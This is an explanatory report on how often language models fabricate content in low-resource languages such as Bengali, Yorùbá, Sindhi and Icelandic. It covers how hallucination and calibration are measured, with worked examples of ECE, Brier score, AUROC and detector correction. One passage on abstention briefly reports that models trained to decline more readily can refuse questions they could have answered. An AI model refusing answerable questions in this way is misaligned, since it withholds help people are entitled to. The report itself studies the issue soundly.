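# Hallucination rates and calibration of language models in low-resource languages

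## What is measured: fabrication, confidence and scarcity of data

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next piece of it in very large collections of writing. Many can answer in dozens or hundreds of languages, although most of the writing they learned from is in English and a few other languages. They also state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Research on hallucination in languages with little digital text examines how often it happens and whether the models' confidence falls with their accuracy. The second question is about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

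In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German, but answered "Harbor Beach" in Bengali and "Albemarle" in Hindi. They told the model to give only a brief answer, so each reply was just a name, without a hedge or clumsy phrase that could have alerted a Bengali reader to the error.

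A model can miss any single fact by chance, so studies use many questions and often many models. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which age range of women a 2024 Nigerian health survey had interviewed. All eight were right in English and four were right in Yorùbá. Questions with the same content in several languages are called parallel items, and they hold difficulty roughly constant. A model may still fail a question about Nigeria in Yorùbá either because it handles Yorùbá badly or because it never learned the fact in any language. Afolabi and colleagues found that missing knowledge accounted for most of the failures on Nigerian official statistics.

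### What counts as a hallucination

Factual hallucination is content that is false about the world. Faithfulness hallucination is content that lacks support in a text the model is working from. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) gives an example of each. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in London makes a factual error, while a model that summarises a passage on climate change and adds a claim missing from the passage is unfaithful to it. The added claim might well be true, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. Hallucination rates from summarisation tests and quizzes therefore measure different things.

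Researchers also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Datta and colleagues count any reply that does not match the reference answer, which would include "I don't know". *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a test set in English and four Indian languages, adds a category for replies in the wrong language. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a set of questions about scientific papers, requires a hallucination to be fluent as well as false. Under that definition, a model that writes ungrammatically in a low-resource language could have a lower hallucination rate there than in English, because garbled falsehoods do not count.

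A hallucination rate can be a share of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), claims, or answers. Suppose a model writes ten long answers in language A and ten short ones in language B. No answer contains more than one false claim, and each false claim is ten tokens long.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in all ten answers | 2,000 | 400 |
| Claims in all ten answers | 100 | 20 |
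| Answers with a false claim | 8 | 4 |
| Hallucination rate per token | 4% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate per claim | 8% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate per answer | 80% | 40% |

Language B's hallucination rate is two and a half times language A's when measured per token or per claim, but half of language A's when measured per answer. Rates per token and per claim can also rank the languages differently. If annotators in language B marked only the wrong name in each false claim, three tokens instead of ten, its token rate would drop to 3%, below that of language A, while its claim rate stayed at 20%.

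This is not a contrived worry. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found that models write longer answers in the languages they know better, which raises the number of hallucinated tokens there without necessarily raising the rate. A strict per-answer rule, such as the one in *CCL-XCoT* (2025), penalises length directly: one factual error anywhere, even in an elaboration nobody asked for, disqualifies the whole answer. (The same rule disqualifies an answer for being incomplete, which is a different fault.)

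Tokenization further complicates measurement because tokenizers often need more tokens for the same content in languages other than English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, measures this as token fertility, the ratio of tokens in a language to tokens in English. If the extra tokens are spread evenly across an answer, they do not change a per-token hallucination rate, because the true and false parts grow in the same proportion. The rate would change if names, where many factual errors occur, were split into more tokens than ordinary words.

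### What makes a language low-resource

In this report, a low-resource language is one with little digital text for training language models. This is the most common meaning, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 research papers and found no agreed definition. Some papers based their definition on a lack of labelled data, others on missing software tools, a shortage of linguists or native speakers, or political and economic neglect.

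Developers rarely publish the exact make-up of their training text, so studies of hallucination and calibration have to estimate how much of it is in each language. They usually use the number of articles in the language's Wikipedia or the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on. Common Crawl runs each page through a language detector and counts it under the primary language found. The detector recognises only 160 languages, so thousands of others cannot have a measured share, and a page that mixes two languages counts towards only one.

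Speaker numbers predict the amount of text in a language badly, though they are simpler to look up. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and about 173,000 Wikipedia articles, while Welsh has about 285,000 articles with fewer than a million speakers. The Nigerian languages that Afolabi and colleagues tested have between ten and a thousand times fewer articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers. Models learn only from text that crawlers can find, and whether people write online in the language they speak at home depends on schooling, the language of government and access to devices.

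Wikipedia article counts are also a misleading measure of data scarcity. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* puts the edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, at 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025, second only to English and about twice the size of the German edition. Automatic programs created nearly all of those Cebuano articles. A low count can mislead too. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, yet models lose little accuracy in it, presumably because so much of its vocabulary comes from English.

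The term "low-resource" is also used loosely. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of calibration in more than 100 languages, classes Arabic as low-resource and Korean as high-resource, although the Arabic Wikipedia has some 1.3 million articles and the Korean about 776,000. One study of "low-resource languages" may cover Arabic and Indonesian, while another covers Yorùbá and Igbo, so results for named languages are a safer guide than group averages.

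### Where a confidence figure comes from

In this literature, confidence is an indication of how likely an answer is to be right. It need not involve a feeling of certainty, and researchers obtain it from three quite different sources.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens at each step. On a multiple-choice question with options A to D, researchers can take the highest of the four letters' probabilities as the model's confidence in its choice, as Zhou and colleagues do in their main experiments. For free-text answers, they combine token probabilities across the whole answer, for instance by taking their geometric mean or by averaging the difference in probability between the top two tokens at each step. These measures reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the fact. If a Texan place name has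 two plausible spellings in Bengali script, the model may split its probability between them and get a low confidence score for a correct answer.

A second approach is to ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer, say from 1 to 9, and rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and measures the probability the model assigns to "true". A self-rating is generated text, and it depends on how well the model handles the request in the language being tested.

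The last source is wording, including epistemic markers, which are phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "definitely" or "I think". Chatbot users usually see no probabilities and seldom ask for a rating, so they judge confidence mostly from wording. The three sources can disagree. A model can assign a probability of 35% to an answer and still state it as fact, in which case the token probabilities would show suitable doubt that a reader could not see in the wording.

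### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Three measures are common in the field. In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of answers, $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

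Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

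$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means that it sorts them perfectly. Now take ten answers, six of them right:

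| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | +15 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | +10 points |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | −20 points |

ECE is the average of the three gaps, weighted by group size and ignoring their signs: $0.4 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 20 = 14$, or 14%. Average confidence is 66% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by only 6 points overall. This difference is smaller than ECE because underconfidence in the bottom row cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two, but it shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not.

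For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the wrong one contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, a total of 0.84 for the top row. The middle row adds 1.04 and the bottom row 0.58. The sum is 2.46, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.246.

AUROC compares the confidence of each of the six right answers with that of each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair counts as 1 point if the right answer has higher confidence and half a point if the two are tied. The three right answers at 90% are each above three wrong answers and tied with one, which gives 3.5 points each, or 10.5 in total. The two right answers at 60% add 2 points each, and the one at 30% adds half a point. The total is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%.

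If the same model gave the same ten answers with 60% confidence in each, ECE would fall from 14% to zero, because accuracy is also 60%. AUROC would fall to 50%, because all 24 pairs would be ties. The model would be perfectly calibrated by ECE, but its confidence would no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score depends on both calibration and sorting. It would improve only slightly, from 0.246 to 0.240, because the penalty for miscalibration in the original set (0.021) was only a little larger than the reward for sorting (0.015).

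A model that answers almost at random can also be well calibrated. If a model guesses on a four-option test and reports 25% confidence each time, it will be right 25% of the time in the long run. Its ECE is then zero and its AUROC is 50%, and its Brier score is $0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19$, better than the 0.246 of the model that got six answers out of ten. An 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model came close to this in Yorùbá in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. It answered 27.4% of four-option questions correctly with average confidence of 29.4%, with an ECE of 8.2% and an AUROC of only 58%. If languages were ranked by ECE alone, Yorùbá would be among that model's better ones.

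AUROC, by contrast, doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 100%, despite being badly overconfident when it was wrong. A comparison between languages needs to report accuracy, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

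### Declining to answer

Confidence estimates are most useful when a system uses them to decide whether to answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Abstention can be full, as in "I don't know", or partial, as when a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. A model may abstain because the question has no answer, because answering would do harm, or, most relevant here, because it has low confidence in its answer. The system usually applies a threshold, answering if confidence reaches a set level and declining otherwise.

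With the ten answers above, a threshold of 50% would block the two at 30% and let through eight, of which five are right (62.5%). A threshold of 80% would let through four, of which three are right (75%). Compared with using no threshold, the 80% threshold cuts the number of wrong answers from four to one but also withholds three right ones. The hallucination rate falls from 40% to 10% as a share of questions asked, but only to 25% as a share of answers given. If every answer had a confidence of 60%, any threshold would let through either all ten or none.

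A confidence threshold chosen on English answers works the same way in another language only if the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy there. If the model is overconfident in that language, more wrong answers pass the threshold than the designer intended, and if it is underconfident, it withholds answers that would have been correct. Training a model to decline more readily can also make it refuse questions it could have answered, and Wen and colleagues describe several cases of this over-abstention.

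### Three claims

The worry about low-resource languages combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, a model that fabricated no more often in Yorùbá than in English could still mislead Yorùbá readers more if it expressed uncertainty only in English.

The first claim is that models fabricate more where training text is scarce. Testing it requires a hallucination rate with a stated unit and a separate count of refusals. Lower accuracy is not sufficient evidence, because accuracy also drops when a model says "I don't know" more often. The claim is wrong if the hallucination rate does not rise as training text becomes scarcer. Across 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found that the rate per token varied but did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles.

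The second claim is that confidence does not fall to match. If so, overconfidence should grow as text becomes scarcer. A higher ECE is not enough to support this, because ECE would also rise if models became underconfident. The LLaMA 3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested was, on average, underconfident outside English. The claim may also hold for one source of confidence and fail for another, for example if token probabilities drop while the wording stays just as firm.

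The third claim is that the prose stays fluent (grammatical and natural to read) when the content is wrong, so readers lose a cue to error. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), for example, one tuned model answered a culturally specific Hausa question about Kano with the wrong name, in a fluent and direct sentence. But the same study's base model answered in Chinese when asked in Hausa about a millet dish, and in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* the main problem with Gujarati and Telugu answers was poor fluency. The third claim fails in these cases even if the first two hold, and text this broken misinforms hardly anyone.

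## Estimates of fabricated content in free-text answers

Measuring how much of a long answer a model has made up requires checking every statement in it. Checking by hand in dozens of languages is slow and expensive, so nearly all published rates come from automated checkers. Each rate depends on how the researchers accounted for the checker's mistakes.

### Thirty languages and a correction formula

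ul Islam and colleagues made a particularly broad attempt. They drew 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias of 30 languages and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write one or two questions about each, in the language of the article, for a total of 51,133. Eleven freely downloadable models from six families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered the questions at length. A hallucination detector then compared the answers with text from the articles and marked the tokens that were false or that the text did not support. ul Islam and colleagues had trained this detector on about 30,000 English passages with planted errors, which they ran through a translation program to get versions in all 30 languages.

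Any such detector misses some hallucinated tokens and flags some sound ones. Its precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, and its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. ul Islam and colleagues measured both in each language, on test answers with known errors, and used them to correct the raw count:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{flagged tokens}}{\text{recall} \times \text{all tokens}}$$

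If a model's answers in some language total 10,000 tokens and the detector flags 800 of them with 80% precision, then 640 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. If recall is 64%, those 640 are 64% of all the hallucinated tokens, so there are 1,000 in total. The estimated hallucination rate is therefore 10%, although the detector flagged only 8% of the tokens.

The estimate is proportional to precision. With the same 800 flags and recall, it would be 11.3% at 90% precision, 7.5% at 60%, and 5% at 40%.

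Swings of this kind occur in the study itself. For 25 of the languages, the detector was tested only on answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors, with GPT-4's own labels as the answer key. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, human annotators also marked the errors. (This cost about $4,600, and many screened annotators quit because the work was so demanding.) In German, the detector's precision was 92% by GPT-4's labels and 58% by the human ones, and its recall dropped too. Switching to the human labels lowers the estimated hallucination rate of the model Aya-23 in German from 11.5% to 8.7% and raises it in Turkish from 10.6% to 11.9%, which reverses the ranking of the two languages.

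ul Islam and colleagues defend the use of GPT-4's labels by pointing to a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of estimates, across three models in five languages. This is weaker support than it looks. Within one language, both estimates for a model start from the same flags and differ only by a constant factor, so the three models line up perfectly however bad the labels are. The factor varies between languages, and those are the comparisons that matter here.

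Another problem is that a detector's precision depends on how common errors are in the text. Suppose a detector catches 76% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. On test answers in which 30% of tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 87%, so it performs about as well as the detector in the study, which averaged 88% precision and 76% recall by GPT-4's labels. If it is then used on ordinary answers in two languages whose true rates are 2% and 10%, the formula gives estimates of 7.3% and 13.8%. The fivefold difference shrinks to less than twofold because false alarms make up most of the flags when errors are rare. Test answers that GPT-4 deliberately filled with six kinds of error probably contain more errors than ordinary answers do. If so, the formula makes languages look more alike than they are.

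### No link with the amount of text

The corrected rates for the 11 models, averaged over languages, ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. Sindhi had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. The rates did not correlate with the amount of text in a language, which surprised ul Islam and colleagues, who had expected models to hallucinate more in languages in which they are less proficient.

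Hebrew's estimated hallucination rate of 17% is high mostly because of the correction for the detector's precision and recall. The detector found only 33% of the hallucinated tokens in the Hebrew test answers, compared with 69% in Sindhi, while its precision was almost the same in both languages. The correction formula implies that it flagged about 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi. If its recall in Hebrew had matched its recall in Sindhi, the Hebrew estimate would have been 8%. The true rate could still be 17%, but that estimate depends on a recall measured with synthetic errors.

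The 30 languages also do not include the lowest-resource ones. Because GPT-4 wrote Amharic, Hausa, Tamil and some other languages too poorly to produce test answers, ul Islam and colleagues left them out. Their result covers languages such as Sindhi, Basque and Urdu, but it does not show whether fabrication rises in languages that the models can barely write.

Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than those with 7 to 9 billion. This difference came from the Llama and Qwen families. The two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma model had a slightly higher rate than the smaller one.

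Models whose developers list more supported languages had higher hallucination rates, with a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.049). Gemma, which had the lowest rates, officially supports only English, while EuroLLM supports 35 languages. Spreading a small model over many languages may increase hallucination, and the gap between small and large models did widen as the number of supported languages grew. However, the correlation and p-value imply only five data points, and the model families differ in many other ways, including their training data.

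### The same people in every language

The Sindhi and German questions in that study concern different subjects, so one set may be easier than the other. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. Each person has a Wikipedia article in all 19. GPT-4 translated the biographies into English. Another model then split each one into single claims and checked them against the English Wikipedia, following the FActScore method.

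| Languages | Score (share of claims supported) | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 82 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 73 |
| Medium-resource, such as Persian and Hindi | 61.3% | 59 |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6% | 34 |

By this measure, the share of unsupported claims is 28% in English and 52% in the low-resource group. The average English biography still contains more unsupported claims, roughly 23 compared with roughly 18, because it is more than twice as long.

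Some of the drop may come from the method. A biography with fewer than ten claims loses part of its score, which lowers scores for languages in which models write little. True details that Wikipedia omits also count as unsupported. On the other hand, Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers that were in the wrong language or kept repeating a few words. Models rarely answered in Javanese or Malay, so this step probably removed some of the worst output from the low-resource group.

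When the instruction was in English but asked for a biography in the target language, the low-resource score rose from 47.6% to 56.9%, while the English score barely changed. The models apparently contained more information about these people than they produced when the request was in Bengali or Swahili, although the sets of answers that passed the language check also differed somewhat between the two prompts.

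*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of biographies, found a much less orderly pattern. GPT-4 was asked to write biographies, in nine languages, of the people who led each country in 2015. English Wikipedia supported 61% of the claims in English, 62% in Swahili and 58% in Bengali, although the Bengali biographies contained fewer facts. It supported only 49% in Chinese and Korean, which have far more text online than Swahili or Bengali.

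The same ranking held for seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each scored at least as high in every language with a Latin script (English, French, Spanish, German and Swahili) as in Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Bengali. Scarcity of text cannot explain why Swahili beats Chinese. One possible reason is that names can be garbled when they are put into another script for the question, or when the answer is translated back into English for checking. Shafayat and colleagues tested the second step. They took English biographies that humans had already checked, translated them into the other languages and ran them through the whole procedure. The average score moved by at most four points, too little to account for a gap of twelve points. It remains possible that models have trouble recognising a foreign leader's name when it is written in Chinese or Korean.

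### Answering from a supplied text

In the studies above, models had to supply facts from memory. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* instead gave five models each question along with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer word for word. A detector marked the tokens that the article did not support. For three of the models, the table shows the share of tokens marked, followed by the share of answers with at least one marked token.

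| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito, 70 billion | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

All five models had their lowest hallucination rates in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic, whichever unit one uses. One would expect this order if models hallucinate more in languages with less text, but also if the detector is less accurate in those languages, because the rates are not corrected for false alarms. Detector error is less of a concern for Danish and German, where the detector labelled about 90% of test tokens correctly.

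The Icelandic estimates need more caution. For a 32-billion-parameter Cogito model, the detector flagged 18% of Icelandic tokens and 18% of answers as unsupported. Both figures can be true only if nearly every token in a flagged answer was flagged, or if the flagged answers were unusually long. The model may have given short answers that were entirely wrong, or the detector may have rejected whole answers because of unfamiliar wording. Icelandic readers could settle this by checking a few hundred of the answers.

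### Length, refusals and vague answers

Models write less in languages they know less well, so length could distort any comparison between languages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length in English by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at set lengths. About 94.5% of claims were correct in 100-word biographies, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words.

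To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues changed the facts in the opening sentence to false ones. The rest of the biography stayed as accurate as before, so early errors did not lead to more errors later. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. They conclude that the model first states the facts it has learned best and turns to less reliable ones as these run out.

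Short biographies in Bengali or Swahili score low even though, other things being equal, a biography with 34 claims should be more accurate than one with 82. The gap between languages that Chataigner and colleagues found would therefore probably be wider at equal length. The same effect could hide a gap in the 30-language study if short answers lower the hallucination rate in Sindhi about as much as poor knowledge raises it. Ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between answer length and hallucination rate across languages (r = −0.05), which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with length having no effect.

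*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares English and Hindi answers of similar length. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 model wrote biographies of 50 people in both languages, making 12.7 claims per person in English and 11.7 in Hindi. A model acting as judge found 41% of the English claims correct and 27% of the Hindi ones. The test covered only 50 people and one small model, and the judge makes mistakes, but a difference of one claim per biography cannot produce a gap of 14 percentage points.

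Refusals also distort the comparison. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented software package names when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest per answer (2.2%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests. The study did not compare languages, but if a model refused more often in Yorùbá than in English, a per-answer rate would make its Yorùbá results look better in the same way.

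Vague answers, like refusals, can lower a model's measured hallucination rate. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) tested four models in Burmese with 99 questions about mpox. A program judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer, contradicted it or did neither, and the share of contradictions was taken as the hallucination rate. The rates ran from 5% to 19%, depending on the model and the prompt. SeaLLM, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, had one of the lowest, about 5% for a plain question, but 40% to 50% of its answers were so generic that they contained little that could contradict the reference.

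The prompt affected the rate of contradictions as much as the model did. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model contradicted the reference in 19% of answers to plain questions, but in 6% when the prompt included three worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A larger Llama model's rate rose from 8% to 17% when the prompt included three examples but didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. With 99 questions, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

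Trivedi and colleagues also asked three models about 50 general questions in Armenian and had people check the answers. When the larger Llama model answered from memory, people judged 11 answers true that the program had marked as contradicting the reference, and 11 false that it had marked as agreeing with it. With this many errors, the program's labels are weak evidence of the true hallucination rate. The study also included no high-resource language, so even a perfect measure could not have shown whether the models hallucinate more in Armenian.

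Hallucination is even harder to score in conversations. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, had six models reply to everyday dialogues in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and concluded that hallucination was rare in Mandarin and much more common in the other two. But many of their examples are irrelevant replies that contain no fabrication and that a reader would notice at once. When someone asked GPT-3.5 in Hindi how old its children were, for example, it replied that it would be happy to help answer the question.

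The automatic scores reported by Das and colleagues also conflict. On one set of dialogues, GPT-4o scored 8 out of 100 in Hindi and 94 in Mandarin on a test of whether a reply is consistent with the reference, but 99.9 in both languages on a second consistency test. GPT-3.5 scored 55 in Hindi and 27 in Mandarin on the first test. The study had no English baseline, and it classes Mandarin as low-resource, although Mandarin is among the world's best-resourced languages. The study is weak evidence about fabrication in either direction.

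### Why the results disagree

Outside the studies of Armenian, Burmese and conversation, the main conflict is over whether hallucination rates are linked to a language's resources. Ul Islam and colleagues found no link, but other comparisons found more unsupported content in Icelandic, Hindi or Bengali.

The unit of counting does not explain the disagreement. The 30-language study by ul Islam and colleagues counted tokens, and the Icelandic result holds for both tokens and answers. If tokenization inflated the rates in low-resource languages, the 30-language study would have been more likely to find a gap, but it found none.

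Model size also does not explain why the 30-language study found no wide gap between high- and low-resource languages. Its largest models had 9 billion parameters, and the gap should, if anything, be wider for small models. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, the share of hallucinated tokens differed between Icelandic and English by 33 percentage points for the smallest model and 13 points for the largest.

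The distinction between factual and faithfulness errors explains a little more. A wrong answer about an Icelandic article given to the model reflects a failure to understand or write Icelandic, whereas a wrong biography may reflect a lack of knowledge or a poor grasp of the request. As text gets scarcer, these failures may grow at different rates. In the Armenian test, removing the supporting paragraph raised the share of contradictions from 24% to 56% for a regional model and from 26% to 32% for the larger Llama model (by the unreliable measure above). However, Chataigner and colleagues and Srey and colleagues both tested recall of facts from memory, as ul Islam and colleagues did, and still found a gap.

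The choice of articles may better explain the similar rates. ul Islam and colleagues wanted about 1,000 articles per language, each at least 2,000 characters long and edited by many people. They found 519 in Sindhi, about 3% of that Wikipedia, whereas the 984 German articles came from a far larger stock. In a small Wikipedia, the long and heavily edited articles are probably about famous subjects, which are also covered in the models' English training text. The Sindhi questions may therefore have been easier than the German ones, in which case similar rates would conceal worse performance in Sindhi.

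GPT-4 wrote these questions from Wikipedia articles, and nobody has shown that they resemble what Sindhi speakers ask. A test of what users experience should let the subjects differ between languages, because Sindhi and German speakers ask different questions, but the differences in this test may not reflect those between users.

This and a correction formula that probably compresses differences make the lack of correlation weak evidence that scarcity has no effect. The biographies are better evidence that a model asked about the same person fabricates a larger share of its answer in some low-resource languages. The results for Swahili and Chinese, however, don't fit a steady relationship between fabrication and the amount of text in a language.

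### Missing estimates for current models

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published hallucination rates by language for free-text answers. The newest commercial model with such an estimate seems to be Google's Gemini 2.5. In the small tests by Trivedi and colleagues, it contradicted the reference in 5% to 11% of Burmese answers and in 42% of Armenian answers from memory. Srey and colleagues used a newer model, but it has only 4 billion parameters.

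Older results are a poor guide to what these models would do, because the accuracy gap between English and other languages can change quickly. In the biographies of national leaders, GPT-3.5 got 12% of its claims right in Bengali and 57% in English. GPT-4 got 58% right in Bengali, nearly closing the gap with English. Accuracy in Korean rose from 18% to 48% between the two models but remained well below the English figure.

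## The same question asked in different languages

Biographies are hard to compare across languages because the model chooses which facts to include. Short questions with one right answer are easier to mark, and researchers can ask a model the same one in several languages. If the model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Bengali, it has learned the fact but failed to retrieve it in Bengali. If it is wrong in English too, it may never have learned the fact. Translating the question into English might fix the first problem, but the second requires better training data or a way to look up the answer.

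### Facts that models know in English

The Irion County question is one of about 7,400 that Datta and colleagues built from facts in Wikipedia. Each is about a place's capital (or county seat), the country it is in, or its official language. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions in English and in translation. The table gives the percentage of right answers, first averaged over the four models and then for the largest, LLaMA 70B.

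| Questions | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, average | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| Capitals, LLaMA 70B | 86 | 74 | 44 | 37 | 31 |
| Countries, average | 78 | 51 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Countries, LLaMA 70B | 84 | 57 | 56 | 45 | 43 |
| Official languages, average | 81 | 74 | 41 | 31 | 38 |
| Official languages, LLaMA 70B | 87 | 81 | 62 | 40 | 53 |

Mistral 7B, the smallest model, did worst. It named the right country for 73% of places in English and for 5% in Bengali and Urdu. Accuracy was mostly higher in languages with more available text, though LLaMA 70B was hardly better at naming countries in German than in Hindi.

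These averages put a lower limit on how often retrieval failed. LLaMA 70B got 86% of the capitals right in English and 37% in Bengali, so it must have got at least 49% right in English but wrong in Bengali. That is more than three quarters of its Bengali failures.

However, the marking exaggerates the gap. A reply counted as right only if it contained the reference answer letter for letter, and foreign place names often have several acceptable spellings in Bengali script. When a person checked 50 of LLaMA 70B's replies about capitals in each language, the automatic mark was correct for 82% of the Bengali replies, and most of the errors outside English were right answers marked wrong. In English it was correct for 90%, and most errors were wrong answers marked right. If all the errors were of these kinds, true accuracy would be about 76% in English and 55% in Bengali. At least 21 points of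 the gap would remain, so retrieval failures would still make up nearly half of the Bengali failures. The German gap could disappear, because the automatic mark was correct for only 80% of German replies.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the spelling problem because the model only has to pick a letter. Datta and colleagues also tested models on about 5,000 such questions from Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions. Average accuracy fell from 61% in English to 42% in Bengali on science and technology, and from 66% to 42% on the humanities. Guessing would score 25%, so the models lost about half their advantage over guessing in science and technology, and more than half in the humanities.

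### Where retrieval breaks down

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which tests recall in 17 languages, describes three steps by which a model is thought to answer a non-English question. The model converts the question into an internal representation that resembles English, recalls the fact, and then puts the answer into the language of the question. *PolyFact* (2026) draws on studies of models' internal workings that trace failures to the first and last steps. For example, a model may not recognise the Bengali spelling of a county's name, or it may recall the right town but fail to write it in Bengali.

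The wrong answers about Irion County suggest a problem with the first step. "Albemarle" and "Harbor Beach" are both American towns, so LLaMA 70B had apparently identified the country correctly. Harbor Beach is in Huron County, Michigan, and the model may have confused "Irion" with "Huron".

Models also answer inconsistently across better-resourced languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) asked trivia questions in six languages, including French, German and Italian. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. Models trained specifically for French, German or Italian often did at least as well in that language as in English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked four models for the same facts, and the spread of answers also differed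 between languages.

### Facts missing in every language

Afolabi and colleagues designed their test to separate retrieval failures from missing knowledge. They asked the same 100 questions in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The questions covered population and health statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across eight models.

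| Questions about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

When questions were asked in Yorùbá instead of English, accuracy fell by 9 points on Nigerian statistics and by 22 to 24 points on British and American ones, because the models know more about those two countries. Of every 100 questions about Nigeria, the models got about 89 wrong in Yorùbá, and they got at most 20 of those right in English. Of every 100 about the United Kingdom, they got about 73 wrong in Yorùbá, and they got between 22 and 49 of those right in English.

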